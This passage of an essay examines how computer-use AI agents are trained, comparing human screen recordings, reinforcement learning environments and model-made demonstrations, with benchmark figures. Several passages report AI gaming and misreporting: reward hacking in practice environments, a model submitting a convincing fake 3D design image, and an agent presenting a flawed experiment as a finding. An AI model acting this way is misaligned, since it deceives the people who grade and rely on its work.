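Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token of text can carry at most about 16 bits, but Ord estimates that a model learns only about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining, because the next word is usually fairly predictable. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model produces a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

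He cautions that the figures are upper limits and that a model may absorb less. Much of the information in text is also worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The exact path of a mouse pointer is worthless too.

Reinforcement learning has worked well despite these numbers. Ord thinks this is because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early agents reached superhuman scores on individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Ord therefore expects models to pick up fewer abilities that their developers didn't train for.

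If he is right, this is one of the better arguments for recordings. A practice task about expense reports teaches a model about expense reports, but a recorded day in an accounts office might also include a customs form, an angry supplier and a broken printer, without developers having to think of them first.

Newer results make his prediction look too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in interactive environments they haven't seen before. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the model's breadth may not come from reinforcement learning, but heavy use of it hasn't prevented that breadth.

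In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes a separate argument about computing power. He estimates that developers must use 10,000 times more computing power in reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as letting a model think 100 times longer when it answers. The estimate relies largely on two charts OpenAI published with its model o1. On a maths contest, 100 times more thinking raised the score from around 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to 66%.

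Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is weak evidence, since the charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another study, a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, which means long chains of thought won't stay expensive.

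The reply doesn't address Ord's argument about bits per token, but it does give a reason the returns may have improved since o1: developers now have better and more varied tasks for models to practise on.

### Ten thousand years of tasks

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for their startup Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how many tasks reinforcement learning would need. They began with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 600,000 maths problems. If each problem takes a person five minutes, the full set would take 50,000 hours, or about six years of nonstop work.

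DeepSeek used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ calculations for this stage. Barnett and colleagues assumed a budget 1,000 times as large, $6 \times 10^{26}$, which is comparable to the pretraining of a leading model. If developers repeat each task as often as DeepSeek did, they need 1,000 times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years' worth. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is right, because nobody knows how often future models will repeat a task.

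Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of screen video come to about 1,255 years when counted the same way. That is an eighth of 10,000 years, but not an eighth of what is needed, because recordings differ from practice tasks. A recording shows the model a worked solution without checking it, whereas a model given a practice task has to find the solution itself and then has its answer checked. The model can also attempt the same task many times and learn from each attempt, so 10,000 years of tasks at 64 attempts each would provide the equivalent of 640,000 years of practice. Replaying a recording only shows the model the same actions again. The recorded hours also include time spent waiting, reading and playing games, while the 10,000 years count only the time a person would need for the tasks.

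Handmade tasks also cost about 40 to 50 times as much as recordings per hour of human work. If a typical task takes a person two hours, 10,000 years of work is about 44 million tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so the whole set would cost $9 billion to $88 billion. Recording people for the same number of hours, at the $2 to $25 an hour used earlier, would cost $175 million to $2.2 billion.

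Barnett and colleagues want to avoid most of this expense with "replication training." A developer takes an existing program, writes a detailed specification of what it does, and asks the model to build a program that behaves identically. The grader can run both programs and compare the results. They suggest starting with small command-line tools for encryption and moving on to websites, professional software and games. Tasks could be plentiful because the internet is full of software, just as it was full of text. Replicating a 10,000-line encryption tool would also require a model to read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep working through a task that would take a person weeks or months.

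The method's proponents acknowledge that thorough tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that the method would automate all work, because a model could become a superb programmer and still be bad at management or at planning outside software.

Replication training costs little because it has a reference program to check against, which office work mostly lacks. No program shows how a firm's expenses should be classified, for example. The closest substitute is what an accountant did, so a company could hide last year's finished accounts from a model and reward it for reproducing them. That would require old files more than recordings of how people made them. A recording would help if it captured the emails and records the accountant relied on, since the model would need those to reach the same answer. This training would still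 penalise the model for correcting the accountant's mistakes.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain describe several kinds of company that now sell tasks and environments to AI laboratories: specialised startups, data-labelling firms such as Surge and Mercor, and software companies that build practice versions of their own products. Laboratories also make environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. The first environments were for maths and programming, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed expected most growth in office work, such as updating customer records, filing expense reports and turning a brief into slides.

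Many of the products are copies of well-known software, including Airbnb, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. Thousands of models can make mistakes in a copy without booking a real flat, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
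| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

A laboratory pays four to five times as much to be the only customer. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments, the software that models practice in. By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

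Cheap tasks can waste more money than they save. Mechanize estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task during training, so a useless $200 task wastes 12 times its price in computing power. One researcher complained of buggy imitation websites quickly generated with AI. The most common worry was reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a programming model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which someone had already fixed it. OSWorld 2.0 reports the same problem and gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

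Work that has no single right answer is even harder to grade. The Center for AI Safety runs the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and has people judge the results. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the team tried AI judges, the judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains one of these errors. GPT-5.5 had submitted a convincing picture of a 3D design, and a judge could only discover that it was fake by opening the project and inspecting the shapes. An AI judge that can't use the 3D software well won't do that. If developers used such a judge to give rewards, they would train models to produce convincing pictures.

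Laboratories also use environments to produce examples for imitation. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say how customers divide their use between examples and rewards. Another said that laboratories behind the leaders rely more on imitation, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run and anyone can add examples to a training set. Imitation also suits tasks where a good example is easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't. So a laboratory that buys an environment for reinforcement learning may also use it to produce examples, which can take the place of recordings.

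### How good are agents in late 2026?

The original OSWorld no longer separates the leading models well, because the top agent scores above 90%. OSWorld 2.0 is more informative, but its scores need careful interpretation. Each agent gets one score for the average share of checks it passes and another for the share of tasks it finishes completely. Steel's leaderboard collects results from different sources, and companies ran the test under different conditions.

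| Model | Checks passed | Tasks fully completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic changed some tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | Tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Tasks that work offline, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own control software |
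| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark team's run, June 2026 |

The test has had two releases with different tasks and grading, so completion rates from different sources don't always agree. In the rates listed here, leading agents finish about 31% to 42% of the tasks, up from a fifth in June. The top figure comes from Anthropic's modified version of the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that its November models are better at computer use, but Steel doesn't list them yet.

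One of the tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, use an old-fashioned claims website, match receipts with emails and bank records, react to an email that arrives halfway through, find missing details in an earlier claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The June agents could click and type well enough, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed the new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work.

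Recordings of offices would contain many interruptions and questions to colleagues, so they might help models learn to handle interruptions and ask questions. Developers can also train these skills directly, in environments that, like OSWorld 2.0, send new messages during a task and include a simulated user who answers questions. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome.

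The companies reveal little about how they achieved these gains. OpenAI writes that Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't say whether that training included recordings of people. Astra's scores therefore aren't evidence that recordings are unnecessary, though they show that a company can build a strong agent without a large public collection of recordings.

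Scores on real jobs are lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that all of this work would still have gone back for revision. When Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but it makes basic charts well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

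In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on 17 November, and none of the six met the employee standard. The tasks come from one research organisation, and many depend more on judgement than on operating software, so they are a better test of general AI than of computer use. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The best agent on it completed 16% of freelance jobs at a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. According to The Decoder, agents were still worst at hands-on use of professional software.

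That seems to conflict with the finding that clicking wasn't the problem in OSWorld 2.0. The likely explanation is that most OSWorld 2.0 tasks use websites and office programs, while freelance work includes more 3D modelling and video editing. Recordings would probably help most with modelling and editing software, where skill consists partly of continuous movements that are hard to describe in text.

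### Were the 2025 forecasts right?

Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 an agent would be able to do someone's taxes from start to finish. With less than a month to go, that has not happened. OpenAI launched Astra with a demonstration of it filling in a Form 1040, the main US tax return, but that is the last and easiest part of the job. Gathering the receipts and asking about doubtful expenses is a lot like an OSWorld 2.0 task, and an agent that leaves more than half of those tasks unfinished shouldn't be trusted with a tax return.

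Patel gave three reasons for doubt, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and some have held up better than others. He thought long tasks would slow training, because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because screen images take more computing power than text. Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, so a group of 64 attempts uses about 43 hours of agent time and yields at most 64 pass-or-fail results. But the attempts can run in parallel, which gives the developer the results in about 40 minutes. Learning from long tasks therefore takes a lot of agent time but is still feasible.

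Patel also pointed to the lack of a large collection of computer-use data for pretraining. Agents have since improved a lot without a public one, so either private collections made up for the shortage or it mattered less than he thought. I think the second is more likely, since he allowed that text might already teach a model a lot about how software works.

Patel's third reason was that even simple ideas take years to get right. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, although training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds easy in hindsight. Of his reasons, this one has held up best, because the remaining failures in OSWorld 2.0, such as agents not checking their work, sound simple to fix, but developers haven't fixed them yet. Patel expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but no agent that could handle a week-long project.

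### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress. Models have already learned from most of the good data in fields such as maths and programming, and a model that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. A model trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago would have explained physics in the terms of that time.

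Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of from separate short conversations. They think the rewards should come from what happens in the world, because a person who rates an agent's plan without trying it can only reward ideas that already look good to them. A health agent could instead learn from its user's sleep and heart rate, and a tutoring agent from exam results. They consider agents that use computers the way people do, through the screen and mouse, an early step in this direction.

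The argument is strongest where attempts take few resources and have clear results. The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so a computer can check every proof. It learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by itself.

A bookkeeper's results arrive much more slowly. The tax office may question a deduction two years after the agent chose it, and by then thousands of other decisions have affected the firm. Nobody can close the same year's accounts 64 times with real money. Developers can let the agent practise on a copy of the firm's software, but somebody still has to decide which answers are correct, so the reward again depends on human judgement. The reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. An agent rewarded for how quickly suppliers stop complaining might pay every invoice, including the fraudulent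 ones.

Even AlphaProof started from human examples, so the case for learning from experience is compatible with training on recordings first, as long as the model then learns from its own experience.

### Recordings as a starting point

A cloned model can give reinforcement learning some early successes to build on. In Minecraft, OpenAI's agent earned almost no reward when it started from random weights, but it went on to make diamond tools when it started from the best cloned model.

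By the same arithmetic, a model that gets 1.8% of its actions wrong in the 500-action task, and can't repair any of them, will finish the accounts correctly about once in 10,000 attempts. If it first learns from recordings and reduces its error rate to 0.8%, it will succeed about once in 50. If every attempt in a group fails, $r - \bar r$ is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from them. With the lower error rate, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success rises from under 1% to about 70%.

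ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained with both recordings and reinforcement learning. Annotators explained their thinking aloud as they did tasks on their own computers, while software recorded the screen. In a further stage, the model proposed actions and people accepted or corrected them, much as in DAgger. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, run in large numbers of virtual machines.

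| Test | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|
| OSWorld | 47.5% |
| Windows tasks | 50.6% |
| Android phone tasks | 73.3% |
| Tasks on live websites | 88.2% |
| 15 games, as a share of the human score | 60% |

UI-TARS-1.5, the full-size predecessor, scored 42.5% on OSWorld. The newer agent scored five points higher, but it had different data as well as more practice, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the recordings. The newer agent was competitive with the leading agents of its time, but today's best agents score nearly twice as high on OSWorld.

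Developers can also get those first successes without recordings. A model trained on text already completes many office tasks occasionally, and developers can train the next model on its filtered attempts. If an agent finishes a task a third of the time, reinforcement learning has plenty of successes to use, and a recording adds little. But on the longest workflows in OSWorld 2.0, the share of completed tasks fell towards zero in the June tests. A model that never finishes a task earns no reward for finishing it and produces no successful attempts to copy. Partial credit can help if someone has written checks for the intermediate steps. Otherwise, a person who knows how to do the work has to demonstrate it.

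## Can model-made demonstrations replace human recordings?

Several research teams now get most of their training data from models' own successful attempts, and their agents score well above agents trained mainly on human demonstrations. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the data, because the newer agents also started from better models.

### Generate, check and keep

The basic method is a loop:

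1. A language model writes tasks, such as "mark the overdue invoices in this sheet in red".
2. An agent attempts each task, often several times.
3. A checker, which may be a program or another model, decides which attempts succeeded.
4. Developers keep the successes and train a model on them by behaviour cloning.
5. The improved model attempts new tasks, and the loop starts again.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every success but also 5% of the failures. It keeps 200 good trajectories and 40 bad ones, so a sixth of the training data shows a failure labelled as a success. In general, if the agent succeeds with probability $q$, and the checker accepts a share $f$ of failures and rejects a share $m$ of successes, the wrong share of the data is

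$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + q(1-m)}$$

The same checker produces worse data on harder tasks. If the agent succeeds only 2% of the time, the checker keeps 20 successes and 49 failures, so 71% of the demonstrations it keeps are failures. Developers therefore need the strictest checkers for the tasks their models are worst at.

Real checkers can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's model-based checkers with human judgements and found that the checkers accepted 16.7% of failures and rejected 18.4% of successes. If a model succeeded in 20% of its attempts, 45% of the demonstrations these checkers accepted would be failures. A newer Microsoft checker, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), accepted 8% of failures on one set of web tasks.

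Programs that inspect the finished file tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that, in its tests, OSWorld-Verified's scripts accepted no failed attempts but rejected about 35 correct ones. In one case, the agent added a column in position D and the script checked only column C. A checker like this keeps failed attempts out of the training data but can teach a model that a task has only one correct solution.

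### Fara-7B and EvoCUA

Fara-7B is a small agent for web tasks. Language models generated its training tasks from public websites, based on what a visitor might want done. One agent then planned each task and monitored for problems such as endless repetition, while another operated the browser. The team checked the results and was left with 145,603 trajectories, averaging 6.9 steps each.

The team puts the cost at about $1 per trajectory, based on a sample that averaged 19 steps. That is little, if any, saving over Wang and colleagues' human demonstrations for OpenCUA, which were about as long and cost roughly $0.90 each to record, or $1.50 with the model-written reasoning. The larger advantage is speed. Microsoft's system could complete 600 attempts an hour on 40 machines. At that rate, it could make as many attempts in about 38 hours as OpenCUA's annotators recorded demonstrations in six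 months, though the failed attempts would then have to be discarded.

Many attempts never became training data, especially on longer tasks.

| Web task | Attempts that passed the checks | Average actions in a success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks found by exploring websites | 43% | 5 |
| Restaurant bookings and orders | 31% | 23 |
| Shopping lists of 3 to 7 items | 21% | 51 |
| Flights | 3% | 21 |
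| Flights, using a hosted browser service | 11% | 25 |

The flight results show that some of these failures came from the websites or the browser rather than the agent's decisions. They also make the $1 estimate uncertain. If that estimate leaves out failed attempts, and a failure costs as much as a success, each usable flight booking would cost about $33, or $9 with the browser service.

Fara-7B completed 73.5% of tasks on WebVoyager and 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web, two tests that use live websites. Its 9-billion-parameter successor reached 86.6% and 63.4% (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara-1.5*, 2026). The successor's training data came from a stronger teacher model, GPT-5.4, but it also had a newer base model, so better data explains only part of the gain.

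In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model write desktop tasks, each with a program to check whether it had been completed. They ran the program on a real machine and sent any errors back to the model until the program worked. Agents then attempted the tasks, making more attempts at those they completed only sometimes. The team also found the steps where failed attempts departed from successful ones and trained the model to prefer the better actions. Their experiments used more than a million chip-hours in total.

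Xue and colleagues' results on OSWorld-Verified allow a comparison with agents trained on human demonstrations.

| Agent | Main source of demonstrations | Base model's score | Agent's score | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | People | 5.9% | 34.8% | 100 |
| OpenCUA-72B | People | 8.8% | 45.0% | 100 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Models | 30.6% | 46.1% | 50 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Models | 41.0% | 56.7% | 50 |

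EvoCUA-32B beats OpenCUA-32B by 22 points, but its base model was already six points ahead of OpenCUA-32B. Human demonstrations produced the larger improvement, 29 points compared with 16, though OpenCUA-32B started from a weaker model, which had more room to improve. The table therefore doesn't show which kind of data is better. Some of EvoCUA's first training examples also came from OpenCUA models, so it learned indirectly from the demonstrations people recorded for OpenCUA.

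In another experiment, Xue and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B on successful model-made attempts. Its score rose by 2.6 points with 20,000 samples, 6.8 points with 226,000 and 8.1 points with a million. Model-made data can therefore improve an agent already trained on human recordings, though going from 226,000 samples to a million added only 1.3 points.

The latest results are much higher. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.6% to 80.2%, using about 115,000 tasks for imitation and another 12,000 for reinforcement learning. When they retested OpenCUA-72B under their own conditions, it scored 59.3% instead of 45.0%. That 14-point difference for the same agent is a good reason not to compare different teams' scores too closely.

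### People and models on the same tasks

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *MolmoWeb*. They collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from a language-model agent on the same web tasks, and trained the same model on each set.

| Who did the tasks | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| A model | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

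The researchers suggest that people explored more on unfamiliar websites, which made their trajectories longer and harder to imitate. The agent also had the advantage of working from a structured description of each page that listed every button and link. In an earlier mixture of training data, adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 model-made ones hardly changed the results.

This is good evidence against paying crowdworkers to demonstrate simple web chores. It is weaker evidence about recordings of experts, since an accountant who has used the same program for years would take fewer detours than a crowdworker on a new website. Training on detours might also help with long tasks, where an agent has to recover from mistakes. WebVoyager's scoring may have slightly favoured the model-made data, because the researchers filtered that data with the same kind of judge. But the model-made data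 also did better on Online-Mind2Web, which has a different judge.

Models can produce useful demonstrations for specialised software as well. *OS-Wizard* (2026) used 10,919 model-made trajectories to raise an agent's score on ScienceBoard, a test of how well agents use scientific software, from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the reported human score of 59.8%. The same training raised the agent's OSWorld score only from 39.1% to 42.9%, so most of what it learned was specific to the scientific programs.

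### Learned simulators of software

Some software is slow to run or risky to experiment with. A learned simulator, often called a world model, predicts what the screen will show after an action without running the program. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They trained it on 2,876 examples from agents using the real programs. Each example contains a screen, an action and the screen that followed.

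In the simulator, a language model first describes how the screen will change, such as "a dialog box opens", and an image model then edits the current screenshot to match. This suits office software because most clicks change only a small part of the screen.

An agent can use the simulator to compare actions before it takes one. In the researchers' example, an agent has to add a password to an Excel workbook. It proposes several clicks, looks at the predicted screen for each, and chooses "Protect Workbook". Over the whole test, these previews raised GPT-4o's score from 0.456 to 0.472 and a small open model's from 0.390 to 0.419. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash received both the picture and the written description, its score fell from 0.392 to 0.365. Guan and colleagues suspect that the picture and the description sometimes contradicted each other.

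These gains are small, and a predicted screen can contain important errors. Excel calculates the total of a bookkeeper's expenses exactly, whereas a learned simulator only draws a plausible-looking number. The simulator can therefore help an agent find the right menu, but it can't show whether the accounts balance.

Guan and colleagues used their simulator only to choose actions, but a simulator can also produce training data. *WebWorld* (2026) used a simulated web to make 8,000 trajectories, and a small model trained on them gained about ten points on each of two web tests. *SynthAgent* (2025) warns that such simulators can introduce invented details. A copy of the real program avoids this problem, so simulators seem most useful for software that developers can't copy, such as a bank's internal system. But building a simulator of that system would require recordings of someone using it.

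### Where the loop gets stuck

A model can't produce demonstrations of a task it never solves, but Yu and colleagues found a partial solution. They divide tasks into small operations and combine these into longer tasks, which lets them control the difficulty. Their system also saves copies of the machine as an agent works. When an attempt fails, another model finds the mistake and explains it without giving the solution, and the agent resumes from the last good copy.

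| Operations in the task | Programs involved | Success when restarting | Success when resuming with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74% | 95% |
| 20 | 3 | 19% | 57% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 50 | 8 | 0% | 19% |

So a model can produce demonstrations of tasks that it almost never finishes from a fresh start. This probably works because the model can already do most of the individual steps. Feedback of this kind wouldn't help an agent that lacked a fact it needed, such as which of two suppliers had agreed to a discount.

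Checking is a harder problem, because few office tasks have an answer that a program can look up. Awadallah and colleagues addressed this for Fara-1.5 by building six working copies of services such as email and calendars. They compare each copy's database before and after an attempt, and a language model decides whether the changes match the task. For other work, *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a checker that searches for evidence and gives no verdict when it finds none. It costs about ten times as much as asking a model for a single verdict. Neither method can establish that a budget forecast is sensible or that a report will persuade its readers.

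A model trained on another model's work may also copy that model's bad habits. Xue and colleagues found that successful attempts often contain pointless steps, and that a model trained on them without enough filtering can click the same spot endlessly. Developers can filter out the habits they know about, as the Fara-1.5 team does by rejecting inefficient attempts. But if the teacher model never double-checks a total, and no checker looks for this omission, the student model probably won't learn to double-check totals.

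The teacher's ability also matters. Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper limit for this kind of training. The largest Fara-1.5 model scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 83.4% for its GPT-5.4 teacher. Training on the best of several attempts could raise that limit, because the selected examples would be better than the agent's average attempt. MolmoWeb's 8-billion-parameter agent completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks in a single attempt, but 94.7% when a judge could pick the best of four.

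Repeated training can also reduce the variety of the data. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. After failed attempts are filtered out, 90% of the demonstrations are of easy tasks. If developers base the next round of tasks on these demonstrations, the hard tasks soon almost disappear.

They can prevent this by limiting the number of examples per task or by concentrating on tasks that the model only sometimes completes, as *SCALECUA* (2026) does. Adding new material also helps. Yu and colleagues' dataset, one of the best made by models, still starts with videos of people using software. They base their tasks on tutorials covering more than 650 programs and look for more videos in areas where the model is weak. The model improved much less when they let it prepare its own training data in each round.

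### What people still supply

Without strict rules, language models often propose poor tasks. In early work on Fara-7B, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to complete or to check, such as booking a flight with no destination. Stricter rules removed many of these, but the remaining tasks aren't necessarily ones that people need done. Recordings of real work show which tasks people do with their software, and in what order.

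A few recordings can lead to many training samples. The Fara-1.5 team recorded people using online services before building copies of them. A coding agent turned the recordings into working websites, which people corrected over three to five rounds. The finished sites supplied about 249,000 training samples, an eighth of the total.

Recordings can also pass on practices that nobody has written down. A bookkeeper may charge one client's courier bills to a separate account because that client reimburses them. A model inventing bookkeeping tasks would be unlikely to include this rule. The system in *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 recorded demonstrations into written instructions, which helped four models complete more tasks than the other methods tested. The agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) can take a demonstration of the task, or of a similar one, along with the user's request. Both approaches need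 only a few recordings of each procedure, far fewer than pretraining would. The bookkeeper could write the rule down instead, but people often forget to mention things they do automatically.

Human recordings have the clearest advantage on tasks that no program can score, such as writing a difficult email to a client or laying out a board report, because behaviour cloning doesn't need scores. Someone still has to decide whose work to copy, but choosing a few good accountants is much easier than grading thousands of attempts by a model.

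## Can an imitator learn new work and surpass the people it copied?

A model that imitates good accountants can sometimes outperform all of them, even though copying them should also mean copying their mistakes. Different people make different mistakes, so the model can avoid some by doing what the majority would do. Learning work that none of the accountants ever did is a separate ability, and harder to get from recordings.

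### Outvoting the teachers

Suppose three bookkeepers sort expenses into two categories. Each always gets 70% of the kinds of expense right and 30% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A model that copies all three equally learns how often they choose each category for each kind of expense.

| Bookkeepers who get it right | Share of the kinds of expense | Model's probability for the right category |
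|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 100% |
| Two | 44.1% | 67% |
| One | 18.9% | 33% |
| None | 2.7% | 0% |

If the model chooses at random using these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, the same as each bookkeeper. If it always picks the more probable category, it is right whenever at least two of the three are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

That is about 78%. With eleven bookkeepers of the same standard, it would be 92%.

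Developers control this with a setting, the temperature $\tau$. A model that has learned probability $p(a)$ for an action $a$ takes that action with probability

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model takes each action as often as people did. At 0.25, it takes an action with a learned probability of 67% about 94% of the time, and near zero it always takes the most probable action. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if every teacher supplies an equal share of the examples. At a low temperature it can, for instance if a single teacher makes random slips or several teachers are good at different things.

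Researchers used chess to test whether an imitator can surpass the people it copied. From about a billion online games, they kept only those by players below a certain rating and trained small models to predict the next move. The models received only the moves as text, not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 above an opponent should score about 95% of the possible points.

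Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until making one blunder that most other weak players would have avoided.

### When the majority is wrong

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players played too similarly. In common positions, their moves varied less than those in the lower-rated collections, so there may have been fewer individual errors for the model to average out.

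Shared mistakes are a problem in offices, where people learn from the same manuals and each other. If all three bookkeepers in an office learned a wrong rule from one manager, a model trained on recordings of their work will follow it too, and more recordings from that office will only reinforce the mistake.

Voting also works badly when one teacher is much better than the rest. If one bookkeeper is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 82% of the time. A developer who could identify the best bookkeeper would do better to copy only that one.

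Sometimes people disagree because their situations differ. Ana and Ben, the accountants who moved the same invoice for different reasons, were each right at their own firm. A model that applied the more common rule everywhere would be wrong at one of the firms.

Screen recordings add a complication that chess doesn't have. FDM-1 predicts an action for each of 30 frames a second, and in most frames people do nothing. A model that always took the most probable action might therefore never click. Developers would need to apply the vote to what the model does next rather than to the exact moment it acts.

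Combining people's strengths seems more useful for office work than removing their mistakes. A model could learn customs forms from one person and spreadsheets from another, then handle a job that neither could do alone. But Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of new solutions or new abstract reasoning, only fewer errors. If a tax rule changes next year, a model can't learn the new rule by combining the work of last year's bookkeepers.

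### Do models improve on the job?

Patel thinks this is where models fall furthest short of employees. In the June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements as they practise. He compared the way users teach models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one start with only written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

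The comparison fits because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, explains. Coding agents keep files of notes between sessions, which *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* counts as an early form of continual learning, or improvement from experience after training. Patel found such summaries unreliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

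Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a programmer would put the reason in a code comment, and an agent could do the same. He adds that employers spend months or years training staff, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training an AI for one job.

In his reply, Greenblatt says he thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each example, but that both gaps are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks AI is limited on most useful tasks by something other than its ability to learn on the job.

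ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) somewhat supports his view. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and professional work, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. Agents can run their own tests and submit their work to a hidden grader for feedback. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models tested, kept improving throughout.

| Hours worked | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
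| Average score out of 100 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

A longer run also gives the agent more chances to get lucky. To check for this, the ByteDance team gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned earlier in the run.

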